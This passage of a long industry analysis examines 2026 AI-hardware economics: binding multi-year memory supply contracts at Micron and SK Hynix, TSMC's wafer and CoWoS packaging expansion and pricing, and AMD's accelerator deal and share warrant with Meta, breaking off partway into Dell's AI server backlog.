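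The $150 billion is a minimum. Accounting rules require Micron to report the revenue it can enforce under contracts with defined prices, which it calculates from the lowest volumes and the lowest prices. Spread over the roughly four and a quarter years to the end of 2030, that is:

150 ÷ 4.25 = about $35 billion a year

Micron forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for September to November 2026, or $246 billion a year, so the guaranteed minimum is about 14% of revenue at that rate. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, made a similar comparison in June, when the total was $100 billion. Mehrotra answered that Micron expected the contracts to bring in much more than the minimum. That is likely while memory is scarce, but the minimum matters most if the shortage ends.

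### What "effectively sold out" covers

On October 28 SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM capacity was "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to 董, the company was counting both the volumes in signed contracts and those it was still discussing with customers.

Signed contracts cover a little over half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028, and the company plans to keep about that share in later years. Nearly half of the "sold out" memory may therefore not be under a binding contract. The company says customers based their requests on specific purchase plans and are very likely to follow through. But customers who haven't signed have paid no deposit, accepted no minimum price, and can still change their minds. The statement also leaves out NAND.

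Asked about HBM, SK Hynix also said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. Some of that demand may be double counted, since a buyer can ask all three makers for the same stacks. Take-or-pay contracts discourage this because the buyer must pay under every contract it signs, but requests still under discussion carry no such penalty.

Micron says customers have committed to more than 75% of its 2027 output. This includes commitments outside its multi-year agreements, which account for over 35% of expected revenue. Part of the difference is HBM, because Micron has separately announced price and volume agreements for most of its 2027 HBM supply.

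### A price band in numbers

Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, estimated in June that a server module with 64 gigabytes of DRAM sold for about $1,500 and that Micron's floor might be around $700. Mehrotra declined to discuss specific prices, but the estimate fits what Micron has disclosed. Its gross margin was about 85% that quarter, so if the module earned the average margin, it cost about $225 to make. At $700 the margin would be:

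(700 − 225) ÷ 700 = 68%

That is above the low 60s that Sankar gave as Micron's previous peak.

Suppose a cloud company contracts to buy one million of these modules a year from 2027 to 2030, at a price of no more than $1,500 and no less than $700 each. It must pay at least $2.8 billion over the four years. Customer commitments equaled about 22% of Micron's contracted minimum revenue in June, so a comparable deposit would be roughly $600 million. In the table, the price negotiated each quarter is assumed to follow the market price whenever the market price is between the floor and the ceiling.

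| Market price | Contract price | Buyer's yearly bill | Compared with buying at the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,950 | $1,500 | $1.5 billion | saves $450 million |
| $1,500 | $1,500 | $1.5 billion | no difference |
| $750 | $750 | $750 million | no difference |
| $375 | $700 | $700 million | pays $325 million extra |

The top row is close to the situation at the end of 2026. If the module's price had followed TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM since the second quarter, it would have risen about 30%, to $1,950. A buyer with a price ceiling from June would save almost a quarter of the market price, and Micron would give up that money in return for more certainty later.

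If the market price halves from $1,500 to $750, it is still inside the price band, so the floor has no effect. The buyer's yearly bill falls by $750 million, as it would without a contract, and Micron's revenue from this customer falls by half.

The volume clause does protect Micron. If the customer now needs only 600,000 modules a year, it must still pay $750 million for a million, including $300 million for 400,000 it can't use. Without the contract, Micron would have received $450 million from this customer and would have had to find buyers for the other 400,000 in a weak market. The customer can limit its loss by reselling the modules it can't use. At 20% below the market price, it would recover $240 million and lose $60 million. Those modules would then compete with Micron's other sales, so the contract removes less surplus memory from the market than it seems to.

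If the price halves again, to $375, the floor costs the buyer $325 million a year. Imagine that it could escape by giving up its deposit. With all four years left, staying would cost $1.3 billion more than buying on the market, and leaving would cost $600 million. The deposit works out at $150 for each of the four million modules, so the buyer would prefer to leave once it expected the market price to average less than:

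700 − 150 = $550

The later Micron returns the deposit, the more it discourages the customer from leaving the contract. If Micron still held the full $600 million after two years, the deposit would be worth $300 for each remaining module, and the customer would save money by leaving only if the market price fell below $400. Once Micron had returned half the deposit, that threshold would rise back to $550.

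A buyer that no longer needed any memory might want to leave the contract even at a much higher price. At $750, its four-year bill would be $3 billion. If it could resell the modules only at a 20% discount, it would lose $600 million, the same amount as the deposit. At any larger discount, it would lose less by forfeiting the deposit.

Under Micron's terms, however, forfeiting the deposit doesn't end the obligation. At $375, Micron could keep the $600 million and still pursue the buyer for other losses. Breaking the contract makes sense only if the buyer expects Micron to be unable or unwilling to collect the rest. A failing company might have nothing left to collect. A hyperscaler could pay, but it is one of a few customers that Micron will want to sell to for decades, so the two would probably negotiate.

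### How earlier contracts held up in 2022 and 2023

Memory makers' earlier supply agreements gave them little protection in the last slump. By late 2021, annual volume agreements covered more than three quarters of Micron's revenue. These agreements did not fix prices, and customers with too much stock bought less. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023.

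Contracts for foundry capacity and blank silicon wafers are a closer comparison, because many were already multi-year agreements with prepayments and penalties for buying too little. Chip companies signed them during the 2021 shortage, and demand for phones and PCs began to fall about a year later.

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, collected payments from customers that used less capacity than they had promised, but it also adjusted some customers' volumes. Its revenue fell 9% in 2023. In 2022, Himax, a Taiwanese designer of display chips, paid to end some of its foundry agreements early because it judged the penalty cheaper than the wafers.

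Wafer contracts held up better, especially on price. GlobalWafers of Taiwan had sold much of its output under long-term contracts with prepayments. It let some customers postpone deliveries, yet its revenue was almost unchanged in 2023, when worldwide wafer shipments fell 14%. Germany's Siltronic also agreed to delays, and its sales fell 16%. The contracts softened the slump, but suppliers often accepted later deliveries to keep their customers.

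If neither side gives way, a supplier may win in court against a customer that can't afford to honor the contract. This happened earlier in the solar industry. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American maker of the purified silicon used in solar cells, had take-or-pay contracts with a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld. After silicon prices collapsed, the subsidiary stopped buying at the contract price. Hemlock sued, and in 2016 an American court awarded it nearly $800 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year.

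Memory makers say their new contracts are stronger than their old ones, and the published terms support this. The five-year contracts add binding volumes, a minimum price and billions of dollars in deposits, which Micron's 12-month agreements lacked. They differ much less from the foundry and wafer contracts of 2021. The record of those earlier contracts suggests that customers in a slump would probably pay a good part of what they owed, but would also win delays and other concessions.

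### Whether contracts end the memory cycle

Hsiao (2026) wrote in *SK Hynix's record quarter* that the memory industry was, for now, moving from boom-and-bust cycles toward something closer to a contracted business limited by supply. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, similarly said in October that long-term agreements were giving the company a firmer basis for lasting profits.

Binding contracts could make the memory industry's boom-and-bust cycle milder. Buyers have less reason to inflate their orders, so makers can judge demand more accurately before they commit to building a fab. Deposits also give makers cash before delivery, and orders that last through a slump help them keep investing.

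But contracts for part of the market can make the rest less stable. Suppose customers need 100 units of memory and 60 are under take-or-pay contracts. If demand falls by 15 units and the contracted buyers still take all 60, sales to everyone else fall 38%, from 40 units to 25. Makers would then have to cut prices sharply to sell their uncontracted memory. Because most contract prices can move within a band, those cuts would also lower contract prices, but only to the floor of the band.

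Micron's terms give an idea of the effect on revenue. About 26% of its expected revenue comes from agreements with defined prices (three quarters of 35%). Assume that all of them have a floor at 47% of the mid-2026 price, as in Sankar's estimate, and that market prices fall 75% while volumes stay the same. Revenue would then be:

0.26 × 47% + 0.74 × 25% = 31% of its earlier level

With the contracts, revenue would fall 69% instead of 75%. In June Micron said it expected such agreements to reach about 40% of revenue, and at that share revenue would still fall 66%. A price drop of this size is plausible after the rises of 2026, because by TrendForce's figures it would still leave conventional DRAM about 16% more expensive than in the summer of 2025.

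Micron would still make a profit at those prices, before research and other overheads, because the module costs $225 to make and would sell for $700 under contract and $375 elsewhere. A price floor would let Micron count on healthy margins for part of its output even if the rest sold at a loss, as much of the industry's memory did in 2023. Contracts therefore make severe losses less likely, but most of the swing in prices and revenue would remain.

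These contracts have not yet been through a slump. Contract prices have risen in every quarter since Micron signed its first agreement, so customers with a price ceiling have had good reason to keep buying. Most of the contracts end in 2030 or soon after, when many of the fabs now under construction should be in full production and buyers may be able to bargain for lower prices. Samsung could see customers lose interest sooner, because they decide each year whether to extend their contracts by another year.

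## How TSMC expanded chipmaking and packaging

Accelerator makers need processors as well as memory, and nearly all of those processors come from TSMC. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion on buildings and machines in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. SK Hynix raised its capex by a similar percentage. But TSMC did not raise prices as memory makers did, so its capex has kept pace with its revenue, while memory makers' capex has fallen far behind their revenue. Most of the capacity TSMC is paying for now will arrive in 2028 and 2029.

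### Why nearly every accelerator comes from TSMC

Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft design competing AI processors and have TSMC make them. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process, with more transistors in the same area and lower power use, though the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.

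Changing foundries takes years because engineers design each chip for one company's process. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei estimated that a customer needs two or three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, and another one or two to reach volume production. By that estimate, a company that decided to leave TSMC in January 2026 would start getting large numbers of chips from its new supplier between 2029 and 2031.

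AI processors share TSMC's newest production lines with other products. The 3-nanometer process also makes chips for expensive phones and base dies for HBM, so a shortage of these wafers can delay memory stacks too. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still took most of TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip design unit, Annapurna, was getting more of the 3-nanometer capacity.

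### How TSMC joins a processor to its memory

Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, so an accelerator with eight stacks needs more than 16,000 wires between memory and processor. An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many. TSMC's main answer is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which works roughly like this:

1. TSMC makes the processors on one wafer, tests them and cuts them apart. It uses only the good ones, because a single bad chip can spoil the finished unit.
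2. On a second wafer it makes interposers, thin layers with much finer wiring than a circuit board. Some are a single piece of silicon. Others are mostly resin, with small silicon bridges where the wiring is densest.
3. Machines place the processors and the finished HBM stacks side by side on the interposer wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
4. Resin fills the gaps. TSMC grinds down the underside of the wafer to reach the vertical connections inside, then adds larger bumps.
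5. A saw cuts the wafer into modules, each with its own processors and memory.
6. TSMC or an outside packaging company mounts each module on a substrate, a small board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's circuit board, and tests the result.

More than 98% of TSMC's CoWoS modules work, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). Failures are still expensive because each one usually wastes good processors and HBM.

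Modules are also getting bigger. The industry measures them in reticles, and one reticle is the largest area a standard printing machine can expose at once, about 26 by 33 millimeters. In October Wei said TSMC was mass-producing five-reticle modules and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript. A round wafer holds about 12 square modules at five reticles each, but only five at nine reticles or three at 14. Three 14-reticle modules would leave about half the wafer unused.

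TSMC is therefore working on CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. Wei said in April that the company was building a pilot line and expected production a couple of years later. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reported that by June the company was speeding up the work.

### Packaging capacity

The figures below are estimates from TSMC's suppliers and the Taiwanese press. Those through 2027 come from 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), and the last one comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

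| | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 (originally 110,000) |
| 2027 | about 200,000, possibly 240,000–260,000 by the end of the year |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

TSMC's packaging capacity is growing much faster than its wafer capacity, partly because packaging equipment arrives sooner. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, put the wait for this equipment at seven to nine months or more. In July, TSMC had still not divided the next orders among its suppliers, some of whom feared they could not deliver on time.

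Counting wafers overstates the gain if modules keep growing. Suppose TSMC doubles its capacity by 2028 while all its customers move from five-reticle modules to nine-reticle ones. Each wafer would then carry 45 reticles' worth of modules instead of 60:

2 × (5 × 9) ÷ (12 × 5) = 1.5

Twice as many wafers would yield only 50% more packaged area, and fewer modules than before, though each would hold more processors and memory.

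Packaging, testing, mask making and other items together account for 10–20% of TSMC's capex budget, or about $6–13 billion in 2026. When an analyst asked for a separate packaging figure, Wei said the company needed flexibility to spend wherever the bottleneck was, and that it was now short of testing machines as well.

### The 2026 budget

| Date | Capex for 2026 | Sales growth forecast, in dollars |
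|---|---|---|
| January 15 | $52–56 billion | close to 30% |
| April 16 | upper end of that range | over 30% |
| July 16 | $60–64 billion | slightly over 40% |
| October 15 | $60–64 billion | about 44% |

TSMC spent $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. About 70–80% of its 2026 spending is for advanced processes. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei attributed the July increase mainly to rising demand and secondarily to higher tool prices, so part of the extra $8 billion covers those higher prices rather than additional machines.

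In October TSMC raised its sales forecast but not its capex budget. The additional sales came from fabs it already had, and Wei had said in January that the year's capex would contribute almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. A higher budget would also have been hard to meet. TSMC had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so reaching even $60 billion would require $19.4 billion in the last quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it spent in its highest-spending quarter so far that year.

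TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a capex figure for 2027. Wallstreetcn cited forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. TSMC has promised only that its capex for 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the previous three years. It would easily meet that promise if the Bloomberg average is right, because it would spend about $137 billion in 2026 and 2027 alone.

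### New fabs in Taiwan, Japan and Arizona

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its original target, but it made an exception for its 3-nanometer process. On its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), it announced plans for three more fabs. The fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. The Arizona fab, whose building is already complete, should follow in the third quarter of 2027, and the one in Japan in 2028. In October TSMC added another Tainan fab to its plans, for the first half of 2028. It also expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometer capacity in 2027.

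Until those fabs open, TSMC is getting more out of its existing fabs, partly by converting 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer production. Between the first and third quarters, the 3-nanometer process's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33%, while the 5-nanometer share fell from 36% to 28%.

In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for four or more fabs, counting packaging plants, but gave no schedule because the pace would depend on the market. Like the Korean makers in their pledges through 2040, TSMC did not commit to a yearly amount.

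Only the first Arizona fab is in volume production. By January, TSMC had begun building the third and was applying for permits for a fourth and for its first packaging plant in the state. AsiaAI.FYI pointed out that some Arizona wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, so the new fabs will not by themselves give American customers a complete local supply. The Arizona fabs also cost more to run, and TSMC expects its fabs outside Taiwan to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in later years.

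### How TSMC decides how much to build

Before TSMC set its January budget, Wei spent three or four months talking to chip designers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. He asked what the cloud companies used AI for, looked at evidence that it was helping their business, and checked their finances. One told him that it had started planning its electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck.

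TSMC could plan to raise its capital spending by about a third two weeks before the first hyperscaler budgets were announced because cloud companies had already contacted it directly to ask for capacity.

TSMC makes its own estimate of the whole market and compares it with customers' product plans, rather than simply adding up their forecasts. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since chief executives have to be aggressive. For example, if two chip designers both expect to win the same data center, their combined forecast counts it twice. TSMC also checks whether data centers are going up on schedule, so that its chips won't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to look at construction and power supplies in the United States.

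This is more thorough than relying on purchase orders, and it should catch double counting and construction delays. It is much less likely to catch a mistake that all the cloud companies share, because TSMC gets much of its evidence from them.

### Why TSMC held back on prices

In January, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company's pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic". He said price increases in recent years had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labor, and that profits had grown because fabs were fuller and more productive. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, estimated that TSMC's average wafer price rose around 20% in both 2024 and 2025, partly because customers moved to newer, more expensive processes. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose much faster, increasing about sixfold in five quarters.

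Wei said in July that customers could not survive sudden fourfold or fivefold price increases, and joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin when TSMC's was 68%. He presents restraint on pricing as loyalty to partners, but it is also in TSMC's interest. Customers show the company their product plans years ahead and design their chips around its process. A customer that felt exploited would have a strong reason to pay for the slow move to Samsung or Intel. Memory buyers can switch suppliers much more easily, so memory makers risk less loyalty by charging as much as buyers will pay.

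TSMC may be less restrained in raising packaging prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* linked the possible increase to pressure on capacity from Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin accelerators. A 20% increase would still be small compared with the increases in memory prices.

### Spending compared with the memory makers'

| | Increase in capex, 2026 | Capital intensity, 2025 | Capital intensity, 2026 |
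|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 47–56% | 34% | about 35% |
| SK Hynix | about 50% | 31% | about 14% |
| Samsung, chips only | 62% | about 27% | about 13% |
| Micron (fiscal years) | over 80% | 37% | 19% |

The memory makers' price increases account for most of the difference in capital intensity. TSMC can earn much more only by making more wafers or more advanced ones, and both require investment.

The percentage increases also depend on what each company did in the last slump. TSMC kept its capex at about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and its 2026 budget is roughly twice that. SK Hynix cut investment severely in 2023 and now plans to spend more than five times that year's amount, so part of the memory makers' growth in spending makes up for earlier cuts.

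Several analysts have suggested that TSMC is still investing too little. In April, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether tight supply would force customers to diversify, and in July, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan argued that a long shortage is bad for a market leader. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30–50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked if the true gap was larger. Wei said only that the gap was very big. TSMC could afford to invest more. In the third quarter its capex was less than half of its operating cash flow, and it ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities.

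In its defense, TSMC says a mistake would be very costly. Wei said in January that investing more than $50 billion without enough care would be "a big disaster". TSMC can't quickly fill an empty advanced fab by cutting prices, because customers must first design chips for that fab's process.

In hindsight, the critics are right that TSMC's flat spending in 2023 and 2024 left it with too few fabs for 2026. Their case against the current budget is weaker, because spending more now could add little supply before 2028, and nobody knows demand that far ahead. Still, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even after accounting for customers' finances and access to power. TSMC used to expand its total capacity by less than 10% a year, and the shortage would last a long time if the company returned to that pace.

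### Wafers, packaging or memory

Wafers, packaging and HBM were all scarce throughout 2026, but the tightest limit on accelerator output seems to have changed during the year.

Wafers were probably the biggest constraint from January to April. The cloud companies told Wei so in January, and Hariharan said in April that TSMC's customers were still saying it. Wei said packaging was also very tight.

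By July the packaging shortage was at least as serious as the wafer shortage. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", and that the gap between supply and demand was bigger than for wafers. This suggests that some customers could have sold more accelerators if TSMC had been able to package them. New packaging lines then opened quickly, but in September Chen still reported shortages of 3-nanometer wafers, 2-nanometer wafers and CoWoS packaging.

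Memory became a more obvious limit in August, when Nvidia reportedly asked for shorter HBM stacks. The request makes most sense if Nvidia expected to have too little HBM for its processors and packaging capacity. But volume shipments of the shorter stacks are not due until the second quarter of 2027, so the request is better evidence of a memory limit in 2027 than in 2026. SK Hynix's October claim that HBM demand was more than twice its supply also suggests that memory is a limit.

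### What Samsung and Intel gained

The shortage gave TSMC's rivals an opening, but there is little evidence that they won large orders for AI processors because of it. Samsung makes the LPU, an Nvidia chip for running AI models, which an analyst on TSMC's April call described as Samsung's first real advance into AI. But the LPU business already used Samsung as its manufacturer when Nvidia acquired it, so the order was not a move away from TSMC. Wei said TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation. Tesla also signed with Samsung, and if tight capacity at TSMC was the main reason, as Hariharan thought, that is TSMC's clearest loss from the shortage.

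Intel's best opportunity is in packaging. Its EMIB technology puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of using a large interposer, which suits very big modules. Analysts told Wei that customers were considering it. Wei welcomed the competition because a processor that Intel packages can still come from a TSMC wafer, and wafers are most of TSMC's business. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms were also expanding. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and cloud companies were turning to Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a smaller Taiwanese foundry.

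TSMC may end up running a potential rival's factory. Elon Musk announced a chipmaking project called Terafab in the spring, and in October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. Ownership was undecided, but he insisted that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used. TSMC was also considering Texas as a site for its own fabs.

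## AMD and Dell as expected winners from Meta's spending

TSMC and the memory makers supply every accelerator designer, so they gain whichever one a hyperscaler chooses, but processor designers and server makers have to win each customer separately. When Meta forecast capex of $115–135 billion on January 28, investors had to guess which of these companies would get the orders, and AMD and Dell were two obvious candidates. AMD signed a large contract with Meta within four weeks, but by November it had delivered only the first racks. Dell's AI server business grew very quickly in 2026, though Meta seems to buy most of its servers elsewhere.

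### The companies analysts named

Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose almost 8% overnight after its spending forecast, even though the top of the range was nearly double what the company had spent in 2025. Some analysts were already warning that capex growth would slow in 2026 and 2027. That warning looks wrong for 2026, since the four hyperscalers spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier.

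CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, was one of the first companies picked to benefit. Bowman (2026), in *Meta Platforms Just Said It Will Spend $135 Billion on AI*, called the guidance the clearest signal from any hyperscaler that year that the AI boom would accelerate. Meta was already a customer and had agreed in September 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion through 2031. But companies usually book rented computing as an operating expense, not as capex. A bigger capex budget means Meta is building more of its own capacity, which could just as well reduce what it rents.

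AllMind AI's *Surging AI Data Center Capex Seen Lifting These Stocks* summarized a longer list of stocks from analysts at BNP Paribas, Evercore ISI, JPMorgan, Barclays and Raymond James. Karl Ackerman of BNP Paribas argued that the spending would help many hardware companies besides Nvidia and AMD. Several analysts picked Arista (network switches). Other choices included Broadcom (network chips and custom processors), Micron, the disk drive makers Seagate and Western Digital, and Amphenol (connectors). The summary treats AMD as one everyone already expected to gain and mentions Dell only in a list of stock symbols.

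The analysts probably made these picks before Meta's January guidance. The summary is undated, but it mentions that Meta's shares fell over the cost of its AI plans, which fits October 2025, not January 2026, when the shares rose. If the picks came first, the analysts chose these suppliers because all the hyperscalers were spending more, not because of Meta's new figure.

Invezz's *Why smart investors are buying Nvidia and Micron after Meta's call* (2026) made the case for both companies after Meta raised its spending guidance in April. Meta attributed the increase to higher component prices, which is a good argument for Micron because higher memory prices directly increase its revenue. The argument is weaker for Nvidia, since the extra money Meta spends on memory doesn't buy more accelerators.

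| Company | What it sells | Known tie to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | accelerators, networking | multi-year supply agreement |
| Broadcom | custom processors, network chips | helps design Meta's own accelerator |
| Arista | network switches | Meta provided about 15% of its 2024 revenue |
| Micron | DRAM, HBM, NAND | sells to all the hyperscalers |
| CoreWeave | rented accelerators | contract for up to $14.2 billion |
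| AMD | accelerators, CPUs | up to six gigawatts of accelerators, agreed in February |
| Dell | complete servers and racks | no direct contract announced |

Arista had the clearest link to Meta's budget, because it has to disclose customers that account for more than 10% of its revenue. In January, the case that AMD and Dell would benefit from Meta's spending rested mostly on the kind of business they were in. AMD was the main alternative to Nvidia, and Dell was one of the largest sellers of AI servers.

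### What Meta agreed to buy from AMD

On February 24, AMD (2026) announced that it would supply Meta with up to six gigawatts (six billion watts) of its Instinct accelerators. Companies describe large AI orders by the electrical power the equipment will draw, partly because finding that power is one of the hardest parts of the project.

AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, says that Meta made a binding commitment to buy only the first of the six gigawatts, and the other five depend on later purchases. The deal expanded an existing account. It amended a purchase agreement from May 2023, and Meta had already installed millions of AMD's EPYC server CPUs and a large number of its older MI300 and MI350 accelerators.

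For the first gigawatt, AMD is making a custom accelerator based on its MI450 design. Meta contributed to the MI450, according to Cyprus Mail (2026), and AMD optimized it for inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests. Tom's Hardware reported a prediction that Meta would use the chips for everyday app features, such as generating stickers and editing images.

The accelerators work alongside "Venice", the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC CPUs. Meta will be a lead customer for Venice and a later CPU, "Verano", and will also get a CPU variant tuned to its needs. The CPUs manage the accelerators and run the ordinary software that AI agents use. On AMD's November call, chief executive Lisa Su gave Meta's Muse agent as an example of the demand. More than 10 million people activated it in its first six weeks, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026).

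AMD delivers all this in a rack called Helios, which connects 72 accelerators so they work as one machine. AMD and Meta developed it together through the Open Compute Project, a group whose members share hardware designs. Before Helios, AMD mainly sold individual accelerators for other companies to build into servers, while Nvidia was already selling whole racks.

AMD planned to start shipping in the second half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware gave 2031 as the date for reaching all six gigawatts. Meeting that date would take an average of about 1.3 gigawatts a year from mid-2026.

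### Six gigawatts in dollars

Press estimates of the full agreement differ widely. Reuters put it at up to $60 billion over five years, as Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reported. Fortune (2026) said it could reach $100 billion. The cost of each gigawatt is therefore:

60 ÷ 6 = $10 billion, or 100 ÷ 6 = $16.7 billion

Meta's binding commitment to AMD for the first gigawatt is worth about $10–17 billion. That would be 7–12% of the midpoint of Meta's latest capex guidance for 2026, but AMD will deliver much of it in 2027.

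Memory prices make the higher estimate more plausible. Each standard MI455X, the version of the MI450 for Helios, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4. Assume that a Helios rack and its cooling draw 200 kilowatts and that Meta's custom version has the same memory. A gigawatt would then power 5,000 racks:

5,000 × 72 = 360,000 accelerators

At TrendForce's 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, the HBM would cost about $10,400 to $19,000 for each accelerator and $3.7 billion to $6.8 billion for the whole gigawatt. At the top of that range, memory would take up two thirds of a $10 billion price, too much for AMD to earn its usual gross margin of about 55%. Either the price is closer to $17 billion, or AMD has cheaper memory under contract, or its profit on these racks will be poor.

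### The share warrant

AMD also gave Meta a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant of the same size when OpenAI signed its own six-gigawatt agreement in October 2025.

Meta earns the shares in stages. The first stage requires AMD to ship the first gigawatt, and the last requires Meta to buy all six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, ending at $600. Meta must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use each part of the warrant, which expires in February 2031.

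In economic terms the warrant is a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for. AMD's shares closed at $196.60 on the day before the announcement, according to Capital Brief's *Meta to spend billions on AMD equipment, stock*, so 160 million of them were worth about $31 billion. At $600 they would be worth:

160 million × $600 = $96 billion

That is close to the highest estimate of what Meta would pay for all the chips, and well above the lowest. If AMD's shares do well enough, Meta could get back in stock nearly everything it spends, or more. AMD's other shareholders would still have done well, because $600 a share is three times the price before the deal. If both warrants vest in full, Meta and OpenAI will together own about 16% of AMD.

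AMD has begun to record the cost of the two warrants, booking a noncash charge of $1.1 billion, or 66 cents a share, in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, based mainly on its share price, so the charge grows when its shares rise. Finance chief Jean Hu expects larger revaluations in future quarters.

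Analysts disagree about whether the warrant is a sign of weak demand for AMD's products. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown thought giving away a stake of about 10% suggested AMD was struggling to win orders of this size on its products alone, according to Jon Peddie Research. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research told Reuters that the incentives probably helped with some sales, but pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. ABI Research saw the warrants as giving customers more power while tying their interests more closely to AMD's.

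O'Donnell has the stronger argument. Meta was buying AMD accelerators in volume before it had a warrant, and Microsoft and Oracle, which are not part of either agreement, were also among the first companies to run Helios racks. Britzman's point does apply to the terms, because a supplier in a stronger position would hardly have needed to offer so much in a year when customers could not get enough accelerators.

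RTÉ placed the deal among the circular arrangements that worry investors, in which AI companies are each other's customers, suppliers and owners. That concern applies less to this deal than to some others, in which a chipmaker partly funds its own sales by investing cash in a customer that then buys its chips. Meta pays AMD with money from its advertising business and receives shares only after it has bought the chips. AMD's revenue from Meta will be real, but it will overstate what AMD's shareholders gain because AMD is also giving Meta shares.

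### AMD's deliveries so far

AMD started deliveries on schedule. It began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter, and Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle soon had their first Helios racks online, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Meta was still testing its early systems in early November, according to a Reuters report cited by 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑*.

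No warrant shares had vested by September 26, the end of AMD's quarter. Shipments were just beginning, so AMD was far from completing Meta's first gigawatt. AMD expects to say more during 2027 about when the shares will start to vest.

AMD's data center revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter, up 97% from a year earlier. AMD does not disclose how much of that came from Meta, but it expects accelerator revenue to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter. Accelerators must therefore have brought in less than half of the third-quarter total, or under about $4.3 billion from all customers. Even if Meta had bought every one of them, they would have made up no more than about 12% of its $34.9 billion in capex that quarter.

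Much more should arrive in 2027. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, up from $13.4 billion in the third, and expects growth of more than 80% in 2027. Its customers plan to install roughly three gigawatts of its accelerators that year, which comes to $30–50 billion at $10–17 billion per gigawatt. A reasonable guess for Meta's share is about one gigawatt, since OpenAI's agreement is as large as Meta's and other customers need racks too.

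Supply could hold AMD back. The company told analysts that demand exceeded what it could deliver and that it was working with suppliers to get more wafers, substrates, packaging and HBM. It had built up $11.5 billion of inventory by the end of September, mostly for its data center business. Su said that AMD knew which data centers its accelerators would go to and had planned the land and power with its customers. That should reduce the risk of finished racks having no site or power, but it would not ease a shortage of HBM.

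### How Dell makes money from AI servers

Dell sells complete systems built largely from other companies' parts and installs them at the customer's site. Dell (2026) says it tests each complete rack before shipping and has it running within six hours of delivery. Most of the price goes to Nvidia and the other component makers.

A customer's order first enters Dell's backlog, the total value of orders it has accepted but not yet filled. Dell books the revenue when it delivers. In the quarter that ended on October 30, the third of its fiscal 2027, Dell took $60.2 billion of AI server orders and delivered $22.0 billion. It must have started the quarter with about $94 billion in backlog:

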